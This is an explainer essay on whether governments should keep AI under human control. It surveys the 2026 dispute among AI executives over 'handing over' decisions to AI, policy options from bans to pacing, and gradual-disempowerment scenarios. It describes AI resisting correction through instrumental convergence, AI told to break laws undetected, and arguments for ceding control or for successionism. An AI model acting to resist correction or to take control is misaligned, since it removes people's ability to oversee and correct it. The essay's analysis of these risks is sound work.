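# Should Governments Keep AI Under Human Control, or Accept Losing Control of Civilisation's Direction?

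## What is being decided?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosis and planning. As it improves, companies, armies and public offices let it make more of their decisions, and governments have to decide how far that should go. Some people favour intervention, meaning government action to keep AI answerable to the public, from testing rules to a permanent ban. Others favour acceptance, the view that governments should not try to prevent changes that AI brings about and nobody directs, because those changes are welcome, because nobody can stop them, or because fighting them would do more harm.

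People who agree that humans must stay in control of AI want quite different things, partly because they mean different things by control and partly because they disagree about what AI will soon be able to do. Public debate often reduces this to a yes-or-no choice.

### The systems in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its developers train it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Later training shapes how it uses them. In mid-November 2026 the newest frontier models included Claude Fable 5.2, from the company Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from its rival OpenAI. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the two level on one index of general capability and Astra three points behind on another.

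Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, its users or people at large want. Those groups can want different things. An AI sales assistant that talks lonely customers into purchases they regret is aligned with the shop but not with the customers.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. One way to reach it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work, and those successors do the same. Progress would then no longer depend on how many human researchers there are or how fast they think.

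It is hard to say how close the field had come to this by autumn 2026, because most of the evidence is self-reported by developers' own staff. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writing for himself, described a wave of critical security flaws that frontier systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams covered the claim in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* in late November.

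There is even less public information about AI that does AI research. Anthropic said in early November that it did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but that statement leaves open how much of the work Claude already does. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants the government to receive reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated. In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), newly arrived in San Francisco, describes hearing people there speak of recursive self-improvement as perhaps a few months away. She sensibly cautions that people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effect on society.

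### What "control" means

"Control" can refer to three different powers. The first is an operator's power to correct a single AI system by changing its instructions, overruling its output or switching it off. The second is a society's power to steer its institutions, including those that run on AI, through elections, courts and regulators. The third is humanity's power over its long-run direction, which includes what kind of civilisation exists generations from now and whom it benefits.

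Suppose an employer uses an AI system to sort job applications. The personnel manager can read any rejection, reverse it, rewrite the criteria or turn the system off, so she has full control as its operator. Now suppose that nearly every employer in the country does the same, because applicants also use AI and each sends out hundreds of applications, more than any office could read. A manager who turns her system off can't keep up and loses good candidates to competitors. Applicants learn to write for the sorting systems, colleges teach them how, and people with odd career histories stop getting interviews anywhere. A minister who dislikes this will find no culprit, since every system does what its owner wants. Parliament could still pass a law, but only if its members understand the process and the ministry can do without such systems itself. Otherwise, society has lost control of the process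 even though every operator still controls their own system. After thirty years the sorting will have influenced which skills people acquire and which kinds of work survive, so part of the country's long-run direction will have been set without anyone deciding it.

Operators can also have too much control over AI for everyone else's good. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI progress could go very badly in two ways: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in a single person or company. In the second case, somebody can still correct and command the AI, but the rest of society has no say.

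Loss of control means that people can no longer correct AI systems, or the institutions that run on them, when the results harm human interests. It could happen in small steps, without a rebellion or a crash, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. This process is known as gradual disempowerment.

Alignment does not guarantee control in the wider senses. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026 by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, is that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. Similarly, a patient whose excellent doctor explains nothing may get well without having decided anything. Much of the disagreement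 is about whether that is a loss.

### From Butler to the handover dispute

In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines may act too fast for people to interfere, so people must be sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing, introduced the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965. He argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how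 to keep it under control. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), welcomed the machines as humanity's heirs. By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly arguing over the same questions, and Elon Musk was again predicting, much as Butler had, that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors".

The dispute became public on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said that executives at rival companies objected to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, people who hold this view draw a comparison with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the car drives more safely than the person, it makes sense for people to drive much less.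 Similarly, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control begins to look irrational, even unethical. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had already rejected any "handover" of society to AI in an essay that TheWrap covered.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the charge "absurd". In a reply printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that people should not trade away legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocrat decided faster and better, and that this case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. He also accused his critics of confusing AI that runs the world with AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a program from start to finish.

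Most of the remarks Mills collected from Amodei concern tasks, such as decisions in "life-critical" cases or the direction of laboratory research. One, from a 2024 essay, comes closer to government. It sketches a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. There is also an old company slide, which came out in litigation, with the words "utopia ruled by god in a box". thezvi finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements and takes the story's "top AI executives" to be largely from OpenAI. On this evidence the accusation against Amodei himself looks weak, but his line between tasks and government is less firm than he makes it sound. Every employer in the hiring example delegates only a task, yet a society can lose control of an institution through many such delegations. Amodei concedes something like this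 for particular tasks, since he would consider limits on using AI to build more AI and on deployments that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt.

### From ban to welcome

A ban is a standing prohibition on building a class of AI, usually superintelligence. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) calls for an immediate ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, arguing against waiting for "another warning shot". On the day his article appeared, American lawmakers presented a bill for a permanent ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

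A pause is a temporary halt to frontier development until stated conditions are met. Its supporters disagree over whether anyone should stop if others don't. Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following in Silicon Valley, favours a global pause but opposes the demand that careful companies, employees and countries stop regardless of what others do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a global pause probably will not happen, and that calls for one-sided stopping undermine the fallback plan, which depends on having people inside AI companies who take alignment seriously. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. A pause can also be combined with a ban. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause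 on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Pacing means slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. But he wants federal law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work within the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller research runs continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's proposal is also a form of pacing,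 since developers could pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient.

Ordinary regulation deals with one model or one hazard at a time and leaves the overall speed to the companies. Amodei was close to this position as recently as June, when he asked for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Even then, he thought the measures that safety advocates had mostly pursued, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were not enough. Within six months he had moved to supporting speed limits, so people can move between these positions.

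Non-intervention leaves development to companies and markets. Among those in power, President Donald Trump has come closest to this position. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also said that "we have to watch it", so his position is not complete non-intervention.

Anyone who welcomes the change must also judge which future would be good. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least no loss, for AI to take humanity's place. Teslo quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis's claim that "man evolved to mine the silicon", but thinks the view is unpopular even in San Francisco. Teslo far more often encountered a milder hope that humanity will survive in comfort while a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes.

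### Why people accept it

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, defines the new word "handoverism" as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. This definition combines a prediction with a recommendation. People accept losing control for at least three different reasons, and an argument that works against one may not work against the others.

Some people would prefer to let AI set civilisation's direction. Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The objections are partly moral, about consent and self-government, and partly practical, with Teslo asking how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

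Others accept it as a forecast. Ball says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) quotes him telling an audience at Harvard, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." He denied that these people think it is good. Someone may expect the handover and still want governments to resist it. The forecast supports acceptance only if resistance would be wasted or would make matters worse. Evidence about what governments can enforce is therefore directly relevant to this argument, but hardly relevant to Alexander's preference.

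Still others accept the outcome as the lesser evil. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by AI was not what he would have chosen, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence, and that the result was "still much better than what I actually fear most", the death of everyone. His comparison holds only if handover and extinction are the only alternatives. thezvi knows of only one plan that avoids handover without being at least as bad: not building superintelligence. The employee's forecast that nobody can stop superintelligence rules out that plan, so his conclusion depends on the forecast being right.

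Wanting to keep AI subservient does not commit anyone to government action either. Trump resists rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, yet he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to his Treasury secretary's account, relayed by VOA. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Ball wants people to keep their primacy and would even consider nationalising the industry. However, *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile review of his lecture in The Harvard Salient, reports that he prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he fears that prohibition would drive dangerous AI underground, as it did with drugs. Alexander, by contrast, wants governments to halt frontier AI development now, but might let a fully aligned AI decide humanity's direction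 later.

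## How could people lose control of where society goes?

In the best-known account of how people could lose control to AI, the loss is sudden. Suppose a developer trains a very capable system that pursues a different goal from the one the developer intended. Whatever the goal, the system will usually make more progress towards it by staying switched on and acquiring money and computers. A system that plans well therefore has reason to resist correction, even if nobody built it to resist. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Such a system might cooperate only while its operators could switch it off. Boudry objects that the argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation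 are related.

People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this. In its scenario, AI improves steadily and people lose their influence because institutions stop needing them, even if each system does roughly what its owner asks.

### What ties institutions to people

Economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well, though far from perfectly or fairly. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of this to institutions' dependence on human work and thought, rather than to anyone's good intentions. People steer institutions explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But because institutions also need people, even a selfish ruler has reason to keep most of them alive, fed and fairly cooperative. A king who held no elections still lost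 taxes and soldiers when his peasants starved. This implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In their example, a customer in a rich city can count on finding a cup of coffee because farmers, crop scientists, lorry drivers and baristas all do their jobs, mostly for their own benefit. She can pay for it because she also does work that somebody wants. If AI does her work instead, the coffee may still be on sale, but she will no longer automatically have the money to buy it.

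In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century. The economy's heavy dependence on people had not visibly weakened when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so their forecast rests on a mechanism rather than an observed trend. They expect a change because AI may differ from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to harder ones. A calculator still needs someone who knows what to calculate, but AI may take over that decision as well as the calculation.

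Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses business to quicker rivals. Training an accountant takes years, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing. Employers must pay payroll taxes and provide safe workplaces for human staff, but they have no comparable obligations for software. When people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, so firms turn to AI sooner.

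Wages might give no warning. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A different model, in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), has human wages falling from the start. It defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people:

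human power = (human wage × human labour) ÷ (human wage × human labour + AI wage × AI labour)

The model multiplies the human wage by e^(−λL), where L is the share of labour that AI performs and λ is the strength of displacement, while the AI wage grows in proportion to 1 − e^(−λL). Suppose the two wage scales are equal and λ is 2, an arbitrary value. When AI does a tenth of the work, people receive about 98% of labour income for doing the other 90%. Their share of income falls below their share of the work once AI does more than about 35% of it, and when AI does half, people receive about 37% of labour income. These results follow from the wage formulas the model assumes, so they illustrate what displacement would do but are not evidence that it is coming.

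Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever, through dividends or a state income, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even if entertainment costs next to nothing.

### Culture and the state

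In this account, culture is everything people pass on to one another, from recipes to religions. Harmful ideas have always been able to spread, but only through people, so an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited the damage. If AI systems come to write, select and even read most of what circulates, an idea will no longer need a healthy human community to spread.

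In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Unrelated systems, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would then start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The persona did little harm, but it is an early example of culture that survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

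People could lose control of the wider culture even if human culture does not decline. Many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more elaborate art than before and have closer ties with one another, yet they have little influence in the states around them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs of such effects in real conversations with AI assistants. It studies "situational disempowerment", in which an exchange leaves a user with a distorted view of reality or inauthentic value judgements, or leads her to act against her own values. Deference alone doesn't count, since someone who follows good advice may lose nothing. According to the paper, the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and more structural than anything in a single conversation, and people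 will probably face competition from other people working with AI before they face it from AI alone. This kind of evidence can show whether assistants impair individual judgement, but it is much harder to study whether many impaired judgements add up to a society that can't steer its culture.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need helped ordinary citizens win schools and votes, and it gave them a last safeguard, because soldiers and clerks can refuse orders. AI weakens that need, because a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits, watch and police the population with automated systems, and run its offices with few staff. Elections may continue, but ministers might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and how to interpret existing law, until the law is too complicated for anyone to understand unaided.

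Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with rentier states, which live mainly off oil or similar income and so need little from their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to care for their people. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are mostly comfortable but have very little say in government. If these two states are any guide, a state funded by AI could treat people quite well and still give them little say. Norway complicates the comparison because it earns a great deal from oil and is a thriving democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its people still work and pay taxes.

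### How failure in one area spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these institutions have on each other can do harm as easily as good. The state can regulate the market and public opinion can restrain the state, but the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to shape both the law and people's attitudes to smoking. A largely automated economy would give AI companies more money to spend in the same way.

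Even a well-meant remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every household an income. Households can buy things again, but they lose political influence because they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. The token tax has the same drawback. Similarly, a state that polices AI-made propaganda gains power over what voters believe, while giving voters more direct power makes the state more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions.

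Dependence on AI makes all of this harder to undo. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), once AI-run operations set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills needed to take back control. This can happen without anyone seizing power, because an army without AI would lose to an army with it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes the loss of skill as part of a cycle in which institutions delegate more to AI because people are slower, human abilities decline, and the case for delegating grows stronger.

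*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone is not enough, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or replace whoever is in charge. A ministry that could switch off its AI systems and carry on slowly by hand has only delegated its work. Its position is much worse if nobody there remembers how to do the work, although the difference would not be visible on an ordinary day.

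### What competition rewards

Evolutionary arguments try to show why people might lose control even if many of them saw the danger and behaved responsibly. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which some minds devote part of their resources to play, art and friendship while others devote everything to growing and multiplying. Under free competition, the second group gradually crowds out the first without needing to attack it. Even consciousness could vanish if it did not help minds compete. A mind that refuses to compete this way does not stop the process, because its rivals outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that under such conditions only a coordinated policy that changes what competition rewards could prevent this outcome.

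Bostrom thinks that ending the competition that threatens human values might take a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a world government. In *What is a Singleton?*, he also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a divided world, a state with a ruinous economic system may lose out to better-run neighbours. Ending competition would therefore also remove one way of getting rid of some failed governments.

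Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation (individuals differ), retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread more than others). These conditions don't require genes. Web browsers evolved too, and Google Chrome's successful features spread even to its rivals. AI systems will differ because users want them for different jobs. New versions build on old ones, and companies copy whatever works.

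Hendrycks then argues that the winners will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others, whether or not they consciously intend to. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would help. Rivals then copy it or fall behind. Because AI generations can be very short, he expects selection to work far faster than in biology.

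In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that the conditions are minimal and that AI development looks very unlike blind evolution, because engineers anticipate the effects of a change, redesign whole systems at once and borrow freely from unrelated models. They find domestication a closer comparison, since breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favour docile ones. Even intense competition among dog breeders need not produce aggressive dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. A newer paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, which Boudry discusses in Quillette, similarly separates "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios.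 Müller, Szathmáry and Steels warn that evolving AI could become risky well before it matches human intelligence, though Boudry thinks this risk is further off than they suggest.

The comparison with domestication is a good answer to fears that AI will turn on its owners. It is a much weaker answer to worries about gradual disempowerment, because the owners do the breeding and select for traits that benefit themselves. If a company prefers an AI that is willing to bend the law, the public is still exposed to the lawbreaking even though the AI obeys the company.

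### Firms that trade with one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, illustrated the point about competition with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, technology companies begin to sell software that does the work of managers, and firms that refuse it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, property and utilities, close deals fastest with one another, and with the help of robot factories they eventually form a self-sufficient "production web". The human staff leave with generous pay-offs. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered, and even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people rely on the web too heavily to stop it.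 It then uses up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

Critch tells the story three times, with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and strict countries relent or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where it hardly matters who is in front, and anyone who stops to look in a shop window soon catches up. Shutting down one company or making one AI system safer would likewise do little to change the outcome. He therefore wants measures that ease the competitive pressure, alongside work on the individual systems.

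Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is one researcher's judgement, with no published model behind it. The weakest part of the story is the step at which the firms stop needing households as customers. A steel mill today sells to carmakers rather than households, but it still depends on households buying cars. To end that dependence, automated firms would have to become each other's final customers, and their owners would have to let them.

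### How fast it could happen

These mechanisms don't establish when people would lose control. An example with invented numbers shows how the timing depends on growth rates. Suppose that AI-run firms, in which AI makes most of the decisions, produce 1% of a country's output and grow by 30% a year, while human-run firms produce the other 99% and grow by 5%. The ratio of AI-run to human-run output starts at 1 to 99 and rises each year by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.238. AI-run firms reach half of all output once the ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.238, or about 21.5 years. If they grow by only 10% a year, it takes about 99 years.

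| Yearly growth of AI-run firms (human-run firms: 5%) | Share of output after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.9% | 42.0% | 86.0% | 21.5 |
| 20% | 3.7% | 12.7% | 35.7% | 34.4 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 98.8 |

The pace depends on the gap between the growth rates and hardly at all on overall economic growth. If human-run firms stood still and AI-run firms grew by 23.8%, the crossing would still come after 21.5 years. One-off measures also have little effect. Halving the output of AI-run firms at the start would delay the crossing by a little over three years, whereas cutting their growth from 30% to 20% would delay it by thirteen. A policy meant to slow the shift must therefore narrow the gap and keep it narrow, either by slowing AI-run firms or by helping human-run ones grow faster. This is hard to sustain because, as Kulveit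 and colleagues point out, the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more firms stand to gain by getting around it, and a country that restrains its own firms may fall behind one that doesn't.

AI-run firms could produce more than human-run firms without people losing control. In this example, human-run firms have grown to almost three times their original size by the time AI-run firms overtake them, so nobody need be poorer, and people may well own the AI-run firms. Real growth rates also would not stay constant for two decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises the gradual scenarios as a group for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. A war, a financial crash or a popular revolt could interrupt that advance.

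### Why might people fail to stop it?

Critch argues that owners could lose out even if every AI system is loyal to its owner, because competing companies may fail to agree to slow down. In the discussion of Critch's post, critics asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't warn the board of directors, and how the system could stop benefiting shareholders if every machine in it had that goal. They suspected that the story depended on misaligned AI. Critch answered with the example of a board that holds regular meetings to correct its AI chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each board would like all the others to slow down too, but they never reach an agreement, and the AI keeps following its board's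 instructions.

The critics also argued that looking after people would cost a rich, automated economy very little, so firms that did so would barely fall behind. Critch accepted this for the long run but thought the cost could be decisive early on, when companies are racing. Suppose all firms use AI, but some keep human oversight and others drop it, and the unsupervised firms start with 1% of output and grow by 30% a year. If oversight slows the supervised firms' growth by one percentage point, the unsupervised ones need about 595 years to reach half of output. If it slows growth by ten points, they need about 57. Both times would be shorter if supervised firms copied their rivals, since a firm can drop oversight overnight. Still, much depends on how far keeping people in charge holds firms back, and nobody has measured that for the kind of AI these stories describe.

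Giving every citizen a loyal AI adviser might help people defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposals, but *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that they are not a full solution. One commenter on that post adds that wealthy people would have more and smarter AI representatives, and reckless people would give theirs more freedom to act, so the gains would go to those who were already powerful or least careful. Another commenter thinks the post underestimates how much such representatives could do.

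Voters could also step in. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests redistributing income to people who lose their jobs. A legislature can undo in a year what markets took decades to build, so this is a serious answer. Others reply that voters will form their opinions with help from AI and under the influence of companies that profit from it, and that knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee action. Decades of scientific agreement on climate change, for example, have not produced a sufficient response. But governments did phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, partly because industry found affordable substitutes, so cost matters to voters as well as to firms. Timing may be the bigger difficulty.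 In the fastest version of the growth example, AI-run firms produce 8% of output after ten years, when stopping them is fairly easy but few people see a reason to. Ten years later they produce 42%, and many voters' incomes depend on them.

Finally, people might keep their place in society by owning property. Retired people live well on savings and pensions without working, and humanity as a whole could perhaps do the same if it owned the land and the shares while AI did the work. Beren Millidge, in an essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, replies that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost its power to entrepreneurs, because the growth came from businesses it didn't own. A fund that bought shares in every company would avoid some of this, though it would struggle to keep up with new firms that never sell shares to the public. Property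 also depends on courts and police to enforce it. Today's pensioners can rely on them partly because pensioners vote and the people who staff those institutions expect to grow old themselves. An automated state that needed nothing from its citizens would have less reason to protect their savings. Even if it did protect them, many people own almost nothing, and those with a good income from shares could be comfortable but have almost no say over the country's direction.

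## Is there a real choice to make?

All of these stories assume that people have some control to lose and could do something to keep it. Some critics say that nobody ever steered civilisation, and others that nobody can stop AI from changing it. A more optimistic group says that AI will spread slowly enough for people to stay in charge without drastic measures. If any of these critics is right, governments can avoid much of the work of trying to keep control.

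### Did anyone ever steer?

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Duncan (2023), who teaches political theory in New Zealand, replied in *Will AI control our politics, or vice versa?* that he "certainly wasn't in the control room" and hadn't known there was one.

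The economist Robin Hanson made the same point more fully nine years earlier, in *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* (2014). He asks the reader to imagine clinging to a log at night in the rapids of a wide, murky river. In that position, he says, it would be silly to think about which river you would prefer. You should look hard at the water just ahead and swim for one of the few places you can reach. Hanson argues that humanity is in a similar position because people coordinate badly, and worse over larger distances and longer times. There is no world government, and existing organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. He concludes that the world would look nearly the same today if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

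In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that any generation gets to choose the future while competitive pressures stay strong. Plenty of history supports him. He points out that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery, disease and stricter social hierarchies should come with it.

But Hanson's swimmer can still affect where she ends up. Suppose the current carries her downstream at three metres a second and she swims sideways at half a metre a second. After a minute she is 180 metres downstream whatever she does, but she is also 30 metres further across, which is enough to miss a rock. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history, argues more generally that people understand long-run effects poorly, give them low priority and struggle to cooperate, but that these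 limits are a matter of degree. It counts the American constitution, the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations among serious attempts to shape the world. All such attempts had important effects that nobody expected, but some still succeeded.

Correcting a mistake also takes much less foresight than choosing a direction for civilisation. Fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and nobody planned the damage it did to children's brains. Governments took decades to get rid of it, and Algeria, the last country where drivers could buy it, stopped sales in 2021. That is a poor example of humans controlling their own history, but it is still far better than being unable to stop. If people lost control, they would lose this ability to correct harmful results.

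Garfinkel also sees reasons to worry, but he would rather replace "losing control of our future" with more precise concerns. One is that even the most powerful people may end up with unusually little influence over their own lives. The captives in *The Matrix*, for example, have far less control over their daily lives than hunter-gatherers had, though they may have no less influence over the distant future. Another is that AI may give people a rare chance to coordinate and take charge of the future, and they may miss it. A reply to his post adds that humanity can lose the potential for control even if it never had control.

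Hanson also argues, in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), that our descendants will soon hold values we find alien, with or without AI. Cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Some of these descendants might hold power over us while we are still alive, so he asks why people fear unaligned machines so much more than unaligned descendants. Garfinkel answers that human biology pulls people towards certain values, and an AI system need not share that pull. Carlsmith, a philosopher, examines Hanson's critique in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* and accepts that people should be wary of anyone who seeks extreme control over the future. That is a fair warning against fixing our great-grandchildren's values in advance, but a much weaker objection to leaving them able to correct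 their own institutions.

Hanson's later essay is also hard to reconcile with his earlier one. He worries that people who see the future clearly will veto it. He says the public saw a vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future fifty years ago and "basically voted no", and that progress will eventually stop if people keep doing this. To fear that outcome, he must believe that the public can stop progress.

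Weak influence may be easier to lose than strong influence. According to *The Choice Transition*, a company can pursue aims besides profit today partly because its rivals can't expand at will, and partly because the rivals' owners and employees have consciences too. AI-run rivals might not face either limit. Duncan notes that Christianity took more than three centuries to win over Rome, and he wonders whether machine learning could spread absurd or dangerous ideas much faster. He ends by warning that AI could one day control our politics if we fail to use our critical faculties, so he evidently thinks we have some influence to lose after all.

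### Is the outcome already fixed?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course people can't really alter. The founders of Mechanize, a company dedicated to "the full automation of the economy", defend an uncompromising version in *The Future of AI is Already Written* (2025), which compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than to a ship's captain. *Human agency at stake* reduces their case to two theses. The first is that people discover the "tech tree", the order in which inventions become possible, rather than create it. The second is that they don't control their path through it. On this view, developers can't choose between AI that takes over whole jobs and AI that helps workers do them, because physical limits and economic incentives have already determined which will be built.

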